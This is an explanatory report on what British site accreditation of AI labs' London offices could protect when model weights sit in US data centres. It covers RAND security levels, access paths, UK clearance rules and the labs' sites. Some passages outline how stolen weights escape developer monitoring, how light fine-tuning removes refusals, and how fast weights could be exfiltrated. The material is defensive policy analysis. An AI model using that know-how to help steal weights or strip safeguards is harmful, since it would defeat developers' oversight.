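# What British accreditation of London AI offices could protect when model weights are held in US data centres

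## Model weights, clusters and research offices

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ researchers in London, but the large computing sites they disclose are mostly in the United States. The British government can approve a contractor's site for secret work by granting it a Facility Security Clearance (FSC), formerly called List X. An FSC is one kind of site accreditation, a government's formal finding that a particular building may hold sensitive material. If the London AI offices received one, the accredited buildings would be in Britain while the models would normally be in the United States. How much that matters depends on what a model physically is and how people work on it remotely.

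### Weights and the machines that hold them

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights, which record how strongly each of the model's internal nodes influences the others. During training, the model makes a prediction from an example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The finished weights are a set of files that can be copied like any others.

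Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. To do this, which is called inference, software turns a user's question into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and converts the result back into words. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, lists only two other things a thief would need. One is computing power for inference, which RAND priced at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which RAND thought a thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

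Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of developing it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that runs a model on its own machines can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, warn that someone holding the weights may get round many of these measures, and that a little further training easily removes the refusals built into a model.

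Training on this scale needs a cluster, which is a set of linked AI chips in a data centre. Bengio and colleagues say the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips must constantly exchange partial results, so developers usually pack them close together and join them with very fast links. Some developers own their clusters and others rent from specialised providers, so the company employing the researcher may not control the building where its weights are held.

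Serving users takes fewer chips per model than training, but it runs continuously. A terabyte of weights does not fit in the memory of one of today's chips, so the operator splits it across several. Each set of chips loaded with the weights is an inference copy, and the operator runs as many copies as demand requires. A company with customers in many countries may run them in several data centres, so a model's weights rarely exist as a single copy in one place. RAND identified five settings in which a lab has to protect them: training, research on the trained model, the lab's internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs for itself.

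The researcher can do all of this without being near the chips. She sends mostly text to the cluster and gets mostly text back.

### A working day in London

The researcher in this example is imagined and works at one of these companies. The security details follow RAND's recommendations for a reasonably careful commercial lab, and real companies will differ.

A researcher enters the London office with her pass and opens a company laptop. So far, she, the laptop and the data on its encrypted disk are in London. She joins the company's internal network, which she would reach from home through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel into that network. She proves who she is with a password and a hardware security key, a small device that she plugs in and touches. RAND's guidance calls for the key at every sensitive action, or whenever a minute or so has passed since the last check. Her credentials, meaning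 the key and the laptop's logged-in session, are now in London too.

A researcher is developing a new way of rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, which involves changing a few hundred lines of code. The master copy is on a company server, but the lines she changes are on her screen and very likely in a working copy on her disk. Her notes on why last week's version failed are on her desk, and she remembers most of what they say.

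A researcher in London submits a job, which is a short instruction to run a particular version of the code on particular data and a set number of chips, starting from a saved set of weights. The job refers to the weights by name and does not contain them, so submitting it sends only a few kilobytes across the Atlantic. At the American cluster, scheduling software waits until enough chips are free, then loads the weights into them from storage in the same data centre. The job saves the changed weights back to that storage.

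Through the afternoon, the researcher receives results, including a chart, an error message and a few dozen sample answers. She discusses them with two colleagues at a whiteboard, and they abandon one idea and keep another. That decision and the reason for it may well be the most valuable thing in the building that evening. Between results, she asks the company's own model for help with a bug, and an inference copy, probably also in the United States, produces the reply. At six she takes the laptop home.

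The weights were never copied to London, though the network alone would not have prevented it. Someone with permission to read the weight files directly could copy them to a machine in the office. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, a terabyte would take a little over two hours. The company's policy, and the software and hardware that enforce it, keep the files out of the office.

### Five levels of security

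The strictness of such policies is usually described using the five security levels in RAND's 2024 study, which are defined by the attacker a system can probably withstand. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional but opportunistic attacks. SL3 is meant to hold against criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, SL4 against most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and SL5 against the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND based its list of measures for each level on interviews with some thirty experts, who largely agreed about the lower two levels but disagreed a good deal about the upper two. It said the lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it judged SL5 out of reach at the time. Others have since built on the scheme, most fully in a draft standard for SL5 dated March 2026.

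On this scale, the rule that kept the weights off the researcher's laptop belongs to SL2, which requires labs to store weights only on servers. RAND acknowledged that researchers at SL2 might still copy weights between internal servers without anyone tracking the copies. SL3 prevents this by confining the weights to a few centrally managed locations, where authorised staff can work with them only through software that makes copying hard or on an isolated network. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, would fail SL3 because they give the user full access to the weights.

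Outsiders have little evidence of which security level the labs have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She said that nobody states this publicly. If she is right, "the weights are not in London" describes normal practice at these companies but falls short of a guarantee.

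### Two things worth stealing

The researcher's day involved two kinds of valuable information, and they behave very differently.

In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier model weights in the terabytes and expected it to grow. It considered this an advantage for defenders, because a very large transfer is easier to notice or block. Size only helps, though, if somebody is monitoring or limiting the connection, and a terabyte of data can also be carried out on a pocket-sized drive.

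Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished training methods, code and results that would help a rival build a similar model, such as a new reward scheme, the model's architecture or a list of things that did not work. They are small, and a phone photograph of a whiteboard could capture some of them. RAND observed that an architecture can leave over a network or "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it than need the weights, since the researchers improving a model and the engineers making it run faster all have to understand how it fits together.

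Limiting how fast data can leave a server can make model weights very hard to steal while doing almost nothing to protect secrets such as training methods. RAND gives the example of a server that holds the weights, accepts whatever code a researcher uploads, and sends back no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave. RAND advises assuming that a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less, because models still work when each weight is stored less precisely and because part of some models may be dangerous on its own. A tenth would still take more than 28 years. But 400 kilobytes can hold over 60,000 words of plain text, so a full written account of a training method could leave within the first hour.

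Stolen weights and stolen methods are also useful in different ways. A thief with the weights has a working model at once, but only one, which will become outdated. A thief with the methods still needs chips, data, skilled staff and months of training to produce a model, but the methods may improve every model he builds afterwards. A criminal group with little computing power would presumably want the weights. A state with large clusters could reasonably want either, and might find the methods easier to get.

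RAND limited its study to weights, partly because it thought they were easier to protect, and left code, architecture and training data to others. The 2026 draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues), written for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the labs, also covers any AI research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities. Its building requirements depend on whether the lab is worried only about losing weights and cryptographic keys or also about the theft of its algorithms.

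### Where security can attach

A lab, or a government, can secure the building, the person, the access path or the cluster.

Securing the building means guards, cameras, door readers and perhaps a ban on phones. These measures protect only what is physically inside, which in London means screens, whiteboards, printouts and laptops during office hours.

Personnel security means vetting staff before giving them access, training them, and watching for signs that an adversary has bribed, threatened or deceived one of them. It is the only kind of security that still applies when researchers leave the office, so it is the only kind that can help protect what they remember.

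The access path is the chain of person, device, network link and permission through which someone in an office reaches a cluster. In the imagined day it ran from the researcher through her security key, her laptop and the internal network to the permissions attached to her account. A lab can strengthen any link in the path and reduce the number of people who have one. RAND's SL3 measures would let at most 100 people run their own code against the weights with limits on output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Shah and colleagues also favour letting few people reach the weights on their own authority, with everyone else doing ordinary development work through interfaces that the lab can harden.

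Securing the cluster means guarding and locking the data centre, encrypting the weights in storage and in use, and using hardware that restricts what can leave the cluster. These protections are the closest to the weights, but for these companies' London staff they are mostly in another country and sometimes on another company's property.

Strong security for the weights, the cluster or the office does not make up for weak security in the others. RAND notes that money spent on stopping malicious code does nothing about a break-in or a bribed employee. Similarly, if a cluster accepts a researcher's login from home as readily as from the office, a thief who has her laptop and security key does not need to enter the office, however well guarded it is.

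An FSC applies to a building. A companion British scheme, Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), checks how a contractor manages its security-vetted staff, so it has some bearing on people. The weights are held at the cluster, under American jurisdiction, and no British accreditor controls physical access to them. Accrediting the London office could more easily protect algorithmic secrets, since a good part of them is in that office every working day. Its value for protecting the weights depends almost entirely on the access path, which starts at a desk that Britain could accredit and ends at a machine whose operator decides which desks to trust.

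## What a British site clearance covers

The British government grades its sensitive material OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. A contractor needs a Facility Security Clearance (FSC) if its work requires holding material graded SECRET or above, or foreign material graded CONFIDENTIAL or above, at its own site. Officials were still issuing notices under the scheme's old name, List X, in 2015, but by 2021 they were describing it as a former name.

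Most of the published rules come from the Ministry of Defence, although each department is responsible for clearing its own contractors. The rules describe what officials must check, but not how strictly inspectors apply the checks. Cleared contractors must also keep their status confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from public records whether an AI lab already has a cleared site in London.

### From sponsor to clearance

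A company cannot apply for an FSC itself. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2023), a contracting authority has to sponsor it. The sponsor may be a British department or agency, an international organisation such as NATO, or an overseas government that has a security agreement with the UK. A company that already holds an FSC can also sponsor a subcontractor, if the government customer agrees.

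The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) runs the scheme for defence contracts. The Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Industry Security Assurance Centre* gives two key requirements for an FSC. There must be a contract at SECRET or above (or the foreign equivalent), and the contractor must need to do the work, or hold the classified information, on its own premises.

The ministry may not award a SECRET contract to a London company until ISAC has confirmed the company's clearance in writing. If bidders need to hold SECRET papers before the award, ISAC runs background checks for a provisional FSC and may look at the premises. Once the ministry has picked a company that has no clearance, the company fills in an application form, and ISAC asks other organisations about its competence and reliability. An ISAC adviser then reviews the site's physical security, management structure and procedures,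 and tells the company what to improve. ISAC charges nothing, but the company pays for the building work. When the improvements are in place, ISAC confirms the clearance and informs the local police. If ISAC refuses clearance, it may be unable to tell the company why.

The adviser returns after the contract is signed and before classified work starts, to reassess the risks in light of the actual work. This can lead to new barriers, access controls, detection systems or structural changes to the building. ISAC repeats its visits every two years at sites that hold material up to SECRET, and every year at sites that hold TOP SECRET material. It also repeats the background checks whenever the company's ownership or executive board changes.

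A facility security clearance (FSC) covers a single site. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, entrusts sensitive material to suppliers with an FSC for the specific facility where that part of the contract takes place. A clearance for one of a lab's London offices would not extend to another London office, its American headquarters or a data centre. The controls may not cover the whole building, since the ministry allows companies to use only part of their premises for classified work, provided they keep uncleared visitors out of that part. A lab could meet its obligations by securing one floor while the people who know its best training methods worked elsewhere in the building.

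### What the assessment includes

The assessment covers physical, personnel and cyber security. The company must also name a board member responsible for security, a facility security controller to run it day to day, a personnel security controller to decide which staff to put forward for vetting, and a cyber security officer to oversee the IT. The first three must have British nationality, though they may also hold another, and must pass vetting.

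Approving a site's computers is partly separate from clearing the site. For sites that already have accredited IT systems, the Ministry of Defence directs questions about IT accreditation to a different team, CyDR. A lab with a cleared floor could therefore still lack permission to put SECRET files on the computers there, let alone on a cluster that those computers reach. According to the update log in the ministry's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010, last updated June 2026), Secure by Design has replaced an older process for balancing risks, which ran through the Defence Assurance Risk Tool. Defence suppliers can also obtain a general cyber security certificate, which the ministry launched in May 2025 and describes in *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026).

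The researcher would also usually have to do SECRET work in the office, because the Ministry of Defence rarely lets contractors' staff do it remotely, and only with an ISAC adviser's written consent. An American colleague who came to London to see classified material would need official confirmation of his clearance, requested 20 working days ahead. If she went to the United States for the same purpose, the Ministry of Defence would want her request at least 35 working days before the trip. These rules would slow down a team used to sharing everything across the Atlantic, but they would apply only to its classified work.

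A company may disclose its FSC only to government personnel and other FSC holders, and must not mention it in advertising. The Ministry of Defence treats the fact that a company holds an FSC as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a marking for the more sensitive material within the OFFICIAL tier, because publicity would draw attention to what the site holds and raise the threat to it. A lab therefore could not cite an FSC to reassure customers, legislators or its critics.

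### Foreign owners and British directors

Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, and Anthropic and OpenAI are American. Foreign-owned companies can hold an FSC, but the Ministry of Defence sets conditions on who runs them. The company must be on the British company register. At least half of its directors, or of its UK management board, must be British and legally reside in the UK. Dual nationals count as British, subject to some restrictions. If the board is split evenly between British and non-British members, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may insist on a British majority for contracts that concern critical national infrastructure or bring particularly large quantities of classified material onto the site.

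ISAC must also be satisfied that the foreign owner cannot use its position to influence the classified work. The ministry considers a company to be under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that may harm British national security, even if the foreign interest never uses that power. The assessors look at any record of espionage against the UK or unauthorised technology transfer, the sensitivity of the material, and how much of the company the foreign party owns. Once cleared, the company must report changes to its board and any deal that takes a foreign stake to 5% or more. It must also report the appointment of anyone who is not British, or who holds dual nationality, to a post with influence over who does classified work.

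An American lab could probably meet these conditions by giving its British subsidiary a suitable board. That board would have authority over the London premises and the contract, but not necessarily over the parent company's weights or the clusters that hold them.

### Vetted staff

National security vetting is the government's check on whether someone is fit to see classified material. The contracting authority normally sponsors each person for vetting. Under the UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021), an accredited contractor can sponsor its own staff, and in return it must manage the risk that one of them leaks.

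Every company that undertakes FSC must also undertake IPSA, but a company can hold IPSA without a cleared site. This would suit a firm whose vetted engineers do all their SECRET work inside ministry buildings. A company seeking IPSA still needs a defence contract with the ministry, within its supply chain, or with an international equivalent. It must also have at least 20 vetted people, or expect to within three years, and one director must be British and live in the UK.

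The standards resemble precautions that a lab worried about spies might take anyway. The contractor must assess the risk from insiders role by role, and keep a register of vetted staff that records why each one needs vetting. It must also have policies on overseas travel, on staff who report a change in their personal circumstances, and on spotting colleagues who behave suspiciously or seem vulnerable to coercion. These duties also cover vetted people at other organisations, such as a partner firm, if the contractor sponsors them. ISAC reviews the contractor every year and assesses it fully every three years.

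Because these standards concern people, IPSA addresses algorithmic secrets more directly than locks and barriers do. Its weakness for the labs is that its duties cover only vetted staff, and vetting requires a need for access to classified material or to sites that demand vetting. Knowing a valuable training method does not qualify someone for vetting. A lab with 25 vetted staff on a defence project would have to monitor those 25 closely but would have no IPSA duties for its hundreds of other employees.

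### When cleared work goes abroad

A defence contractor that wants to pass classified work to another company uses the F1686 procedure, named after its application form. The Ministry of Defence issued the current version in April 2026, in *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes*. The procedure covers any recipient company, British or foreign, that has no direct relationship with the ministry for that programme. On a plain reading, this includes a contractor's American parent company. The procedure applies even without a subcontract, because the ministry counts any release of classified material in support of one of its programmes as collaboration.

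What the contractor has to do depends on the grading of the material and the location of the recipient.

| Grading | Recipient in the UK | Recipient overseas |
|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | Consult the ministry's project team | Consult the ministry's project team |
| OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | Consult the project team | Obtain F1686 approval |
| SECRET or above | Confirm that the recipient's site holds an FSC; if it has none, apply through F1686 to start the clearance | Obtain F1686 approval, which requires the site to hold a clearance already |

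For SECRET work overseas, the contractor sends form F1686 to the ministry's project team, with a copy to ISAC. The project team decides whether the work may go ahead. ISAC can check the site's status with the host country's security authority, and it then arranges for that authority to oversee security there. British officials rely on the host country's assurance and do not accredit the building themselves. The Official Secrets Act is ineffective in a foreign subcontract, so ISAC supplies special contract terms. F1686 approval does not replace an export licence, which the contractor may also need.

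Approval covers one recipient at a time. If the foreign company wants to pass the work on, it must apply through the original contractor. When the work ends, the classified material normally has to come back to that contractor for disposal.

### A lab with no classified contract

A lab that does only commercial work in London, and whose weights carry no government classification, might want an FSC because it worries about foreign spies.

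The published rules give the lab no direct route to a clearance. It cannot request one, and no department has a contract with the lab that would give it a reason to act as sponsor. The value of the weights does not help, because the Ministry of Defence requires a legitimate reason to safeguard *classified* material on the premises. The lab cannot use IPSA either, since it has no defence contract.

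The government might be able to classify the weights, but its normal means of doing so also depend on a contract. The customer sends the contractor a Security Aspects Letter, which lists the classified parts of the work and their levels, including things the contractor will produce. The Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) goes further by requiring British defence suppliers to submit their self-funded defence projects to the ministry for grading, including "equipment of defence importance" that owes nothing to defence contracts. A lab with even a modest, unclassified ministry contract could therefore have to consider whether a very capable model counts. The provision seems intended for hardware, since its examples are aircraft, military vehicles and ships, and it offers no guidance on general-purpose AI. Even if the ministry graded a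 model SECRET, the lab would have a reason for an FSC but would still need a sponsor.

The lab could take on some classified work. A British department might, for example, want it to keep SECRET test results about its models at the London office. The American government could also sponsor the clearance if it needed the London staff to hold its classified material. The office would then get locks, inspections and named security officers, and the ministry points out that the same controls can protect a supplier's own technology and expertise.

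That side benefit is real, but it would depend on the lab's choices. The government's requirements would apply to the contract material, and the lab could still leave its reward schemes and failed experiments on whiteboards. The weights would stay in the United States under whatever security the company had chosen. At the end of the contract, the sponsor would have the classified material removed or destroyed and tell ISAC that the company no longer did classified work, so the reason for the clearance would no longer exist.

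### A model tuned on SECRET data

A lab might win a defence ministry contract to tune one of its models on SECRET data, such as intelligence reports or sensor readings. Because tuning changes the weights, the customer has to decide in the Security Aspects Letter whether the new weights are SECRET too. The lab can query the decision.

The Ministry of Defence gives no example involving a trained model. Its nearest example is a radio transmitter that is unclassified except for its frequency, which is SECRET. During manufacture, the contractor has to protect only the components that could reveal the frequency. Once assembled, the whole transmitter becomes SECRET. If nobody could find the frequency without taking the transmitter apart, it may be enough to guard against someone doing so.

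For a model, the question is whether someone who held the weights could recover the SECRET data from them. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and it is hard to prove that a given model never will. A cautious customer would presumably grade the tuned weights SECRET, at least until someone showed that the data could not be recovered. The original weights, which were not trained on that data, could remain an ordinary commercial product. Some tuning methods save the changes as a small separate file. The lab might then need to treat only that file as SECRET in storage, and the combined model as SECRET whenever it ran.

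If the tuned weights are SECRET, the simplest place to keep them is a government site. The lab would then need vetted staff but no FSC, because an FSC concerns material on the contractor's own premises. The lab could also keep them at its own or another company's British data centre, if that site had an FSC and approved IT. The London office could not hold a working copy without suitable chips, but it would need its own clearance if researchers there read the model's SECRET answers on their screens. One of the Ministry of Defence's current notices to industry sets cloud security controls for OFFICIAL information, but none of the notices' titles mentions cloud computing at SECRET. Officials may cover that subject in the restricted guidance they share with cleared companies.

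A cluster in the United States would need several approvals. If the lab's British subsidiary held the contract, it would send an F1686 application to the ministry's project team and copy in ISAC. The project team could approve the application only if the American site already held a valid clearance, and the American security authority would oversee it. If the lab rented the cluster, the data centre's operator would presumably need approval as well as the lab's parent company. At the end of the contract, the lab would have to account for every copy of the weights, including backups and inference copies, which is harder than returning paper documents.

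A clearance for the London office would show that the office sending the material could hold it at SECRET. It would show nothing about the American cluster, so the approval would still depend on that site.

Some labs may have an easier path because they already work with the American military. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks (MLex, *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work*, 2026). Those networks belong to the department, and signing such an agreement does not make a lab's ordinary training cluster a cleared site. To put British material on an American government network for a joint project, the Ministry of Defence would use a separate written authorisation instead of the F1686 form.

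### Advice that needs no contract

A lab without a contract can still follow official advice. In the UK government's *Open letter to business leaders*, sent in spring 2026 as AI systems became better at hacking, ministers pointed firms to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, for guidance that any business can use. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, lists the main recommendations in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Boards should follow a code of practice on cyber governance. Companies should obtain Cyber Essentials, a certificate for protection against the most common attacks, and join the NCSC's free Early Warning service. The government then invited companies to sign a voluntary pledge along similar lines. Signatories also require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, according to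 the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*.

A frontier lab needs much more than protection against common attacks. The Ministry of Defence designs FSC controls against the serious threats that worry the labs, such as state-sponsored espionage. A commercial lab without a contract can get free advice on protecting itself from ordinary criminals more easily than an official inspection of its defences against spies.

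A lab can, however, copy the personnel standards. The government based IPSA on published guidance from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which became the National Protective Security Authority in 2023. A lab could write the same insider risk assessments and travel policies for all its researchers without asking anyone's permission. But it would lack the vetting and an outside assessor to confirm that it was following its own rules.

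The UK government's most relevant work on protecting weights is a research programme on computing clusters, which *Secure AI infrastructure* announced in January 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI (the government's AI Security Institute) and the NCSC run it. In a call for information, the government asked companies and researchers for views on hardware that proves which software a machine is running, technical barriers to copying weights, and ways to detect data leaving through the fast links between chips. It did not propose to accredit anyone.

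As of October 2026, there appears to be no published proposal to accredit the London offices of Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. Searches found only related ideas. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the company agreed to give AISI priority access to its models and to work with the government on cyber resilience. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, covers access for outsiders who need to test or study a model. According to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, wanted accredited security training to be a grant condition for new university researchers. In the United States, RAND has described a programme that would authorise AI developers for federal use, and an industry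 consortium that would certify firms.

Ministers announced further plans on 12 October 2026. The plans include using AI to find flaws in government systems, working out how to contain AI agents that go wrong, and amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

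## Where the three labs keep people, compute and weights

The protection a British site clearance could offer in London depends on which buildings the labs use and what their staff do there. The public record is fairly good on both points, because landlords announce large leases, British subsidiaries file annual accounts, and the companies publicise their hiring. It is much worse on model weights, because labs do not normally publish where they store them. Outsiders have to infer the location from contracts for computing power and from cloud companies' promises about customer data.

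### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has the largest London operation of the three, though published headcounts vary. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) puts its UK workforce at around 2,000. Figures for the London office are lower and come from a union campaign. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the unions were seeking to represent around 1,000 staff there, and Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) put the number at 1,200 in December. Both figures count the people a union would represent and may leave others out. WIRED described the group as staff in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The London total is probably between 1,200 and 2,000.

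DeepMind's staff are due to move into Google's new £1 billion European headquarters at King's Cross, which was close to opening in April 2026, according to LBC's *OpenAI to expand UK workforce with new London site*. They will presumably share it with other Google employees, and any cleared part of the building might hold only a small fraction of DeepMind's researchers.

DeepMind's corporate structure would also complicate accreditation. In its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the British subsidiary describes its business as research and development for other companies in the Alphabet group, which owns Google. Those companies paid it £1,325 million that year and directly employ its whole workforce. A sponsor would therefore have to establish which Alphabet company occupies the office, which one employs the researchers and which one would sign the contract. The employer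 would presumably be responsible for managing vetted staff, but it might not be the company that held the site clearance.

The same accounts suggest that DeepMind has no large cluster in its British offices. The subsidiary used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, a figure it partly estimated, which averages about 0.84 megawatts. One building that Anthropic has agreed to rent in West Virginia would supply about 460 megawatts, more than 500 times as much. The subsidiary evidently does not train frontier models on its own premises. Its energy figure covers only operations that it controls, so it does not show what other Alphabet companies run in British data centres.

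The classified contract needed for any clearance could also meet opposition inside DeepMind, because the staff behind the union campaign object to military work. Organisers told Steinhorn that they want a right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let armies automate killing. In November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles British disputes over union recognition, to open the way to a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith from the outset. A contract to hold SECRET results from safety tests might meet less resistance than one for weapons, but management would have to make the case for it to its researchers.

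Google DeepMind says on its *Careers* page that it trains its models on the infrastructure of its parent company, Google, using chips that Google designs, and deploys them through the same global infrastructure. The page names no sites. Google trained PaLM, a forerunner of the current Gemini models, in an Oklahoma data centre, according to its 2022 paper on the model. In 2023 Google reported that training the largest of the first Gemini models had spanned several data centres, but did not name them. The weights of that model were therefore probably in more than one building even before release.

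### Anthropic

CoStar News (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had leased 158,000 square feet at One Triton Square, near Euston. At the time, Anthropic had around 200 people at 107 Cheapside, in the City of London, and it says the new office is for about 800. CoStar thought the space was far more than 800 people needed and took it as a sign of rapid expansion. At the density OpenAI plans for its own new London office, the space would hold about 970 people.

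Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, called London "one of our most important research and commercial hubs outside the US" (CDO Magazine, *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees*, 2026). White said the London staff included around 60 AI safety researchers (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion*, 2026).

Those 60 researchers may matter more to the security of the weights than the size of the office. If some of them use the research tools that, as RAND noted, give full access to the weights, they would need wider permissions than a much larger sales team, and perhaps wider than engineers who only call the model through an interface. Anthropic does not appear to have published what its London researchers can access.

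A clearance granted for Cheapside would not carry over when staff move to Euston, so the British government would do better to inspect the new building. Anthropic could presumably install barriers and separate networks more cheaply while fitting it out than afterwards.

Anthropic rents its large-scale computing from several companies. In October 2025 Amazon said that Anthropic was building and running its Claude models on Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Amazon-designed chips centred on a site in Indiana. Anthropic has since signed many more computing contracts.

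One of the largest computing deals is with Nscale, a two-year-old London firm. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay it $45 billion over six years for computing power at Monarch, its data-centre campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). The deal covers about 460 megawatts in the first of three buildings, which Nscale will fill with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The first chips should start running in late 2027. The finished campus would reach about 1,350 megawatts, and planning documents put its cost at about $71 billion, including an on-site power plant and $47 billion of chips.

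Anthropic may take more of the campus. In October 2026 Reuters reported that it was in talks for a second building of the same size, in a deal worth about another $45 billion, and that it has first refusal on the third (*Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal*, carried by The Korea Times). The report relies on one unnamed person, who warned that the details could change. The August deal has better support, because Nscale names Anthropic as an expected major customer in the prospectus for its planned American share listing, and a company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors.

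The completion date is less certain than the contract. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the site in March 2026. It withdrew during the summer, according to the Reuters story, after grid connection delays had pushed the expected supply date into the 2030s. Anthropic's late-2027 date presumably depends on the on-site power plant.

Nscale is British, but that gives Britain little control over the weights that Anthropic would keep at Monarch, because the building, its guards and its cables would be under American jurisdiction. Data-centre operators commonly manage machines remotely, and if some of Nscale's engineers did so from London, they would have a path to the cluster from an office that Anthropic does not run. What they could reach would depend on the contract and on whether Anthropic kept the weights encrypted while the chips were using them. The two companies do not appear to have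 published those terms.

The locations in other deals are less clear. In August 2026 Anthropic announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that will develop and operate American data centres for Anthropic alone. Funds run by the asset manager Macquarie will own it jointly with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and Anthropic will pay rent. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*, pointed out that the partners gave no sites, capacity or timetable. Dina also cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had borrowed $35 billion, with Google's backing, to lease chips at five data centres. Stanciuc mentions deals worth $50 billion with the cloud company Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX. Anthropic said in 2025 that the Fluidstack deal would include sites in Texas and New York.

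Outsiders can be confident that Anthropic will use a great deal of American computing power, but it is much less clear how many American buildings will hold its weights. Each landlord also brings staff and contractors who can get near the machines.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had about 200 people in London in April 2026, about 30 of them researchers, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026). The rest worked in engineering, sales, customer support, policy and similar jobs. The company had leased 88,500 square feet at King's Cross, with room for 544 people, and planned to open the office in 2027. OpenAI has grown quickly in Britain, where its subsidiary employed an average of only 110 people during 2025, according to accounts reported in Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026).

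A headcount of 30 researchers understates how much research the London office supports. The subsidiary reported research and development costs of £117.8 million in 2025, up from £48.2 million in 2024 and equal to about 45% of its administrative expenses. These costs presumably cover engineers as well as people with "researcher" in their job title. Like DeepMind's British company, the subsidiary charges this work to its parent.

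OpenAI has been more specific than the other two labs about the work it wants done in London. In February 2026 it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States and that researchers there would "own key components" of developing its frontier models, Tech.eu reported. It listed data, evaluation, alignment (making models behave as intended) and reliability. Verdict's *OpenAI secures permanent London office following Stargate UK pause* reports that London teams already contribute to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and to its latest models, and that the head of the London site, Phoebe Thacker, also runs the company's data research programmes worldwide.

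Work on data and evaluation produces algorithmic secrets. A developer learns through costly experiments which data improves a model, in what proportions and at what stage of training. Evaluation results show which experiments failed.

OpenAI's disclosed computing sites are mostly American. In September 2025 it said it had begun early training and inference work at Abilene, Texas, the first campus of Stargate, its programme of very large data centres. It named further sites in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio, and put the programme's planned American capacity at nearly seven gigawatts. It had announced a campus in Abu Dhabi earlier that year. A British project, Stargate UK, would have run OpenAI's models locally for sensitive users such as banks and national security bodies, but Quartz reported that the company paused it in April 2026.

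### How far the record supports "mainly in the United States"

The belief that the labs keep their weights mainly in the United States is based largely on where they train, because a cluster has to hold the weights of any model it is training. OpenAI says that it trains at Abilene, which implies that weights are there. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic and Project Rainier, but it applies to Google's Oklahoma site only for an old model.

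This is good evidence that copies of the weights are in the United States, but weaker evidence about other countries. A lab that trains in Texas could also keep a backup in Ireland and an inference copy in Slough. A backup is the hardest to trace because storing it takes no AI chips and almost no power, so neither a property deal nor an energy contract would reveal it.

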